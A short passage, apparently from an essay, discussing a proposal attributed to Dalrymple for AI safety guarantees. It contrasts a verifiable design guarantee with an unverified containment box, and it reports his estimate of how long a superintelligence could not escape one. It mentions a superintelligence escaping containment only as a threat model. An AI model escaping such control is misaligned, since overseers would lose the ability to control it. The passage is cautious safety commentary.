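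This part of the proposal is precise enough to serve as a guarantee, because anyone who found a second design that scored equally well would refute it. The container has no such guarantee. Dalrymple thinks a superintelligence could not escape from one for at least another 20 or 30 years, but he says the highest level of security for AI models is beyond current technology. Researchers can reasonably try to build such a container, but nobody should rely on that estimate to run a dangerous system until one has been built and attackers have tried to break it.
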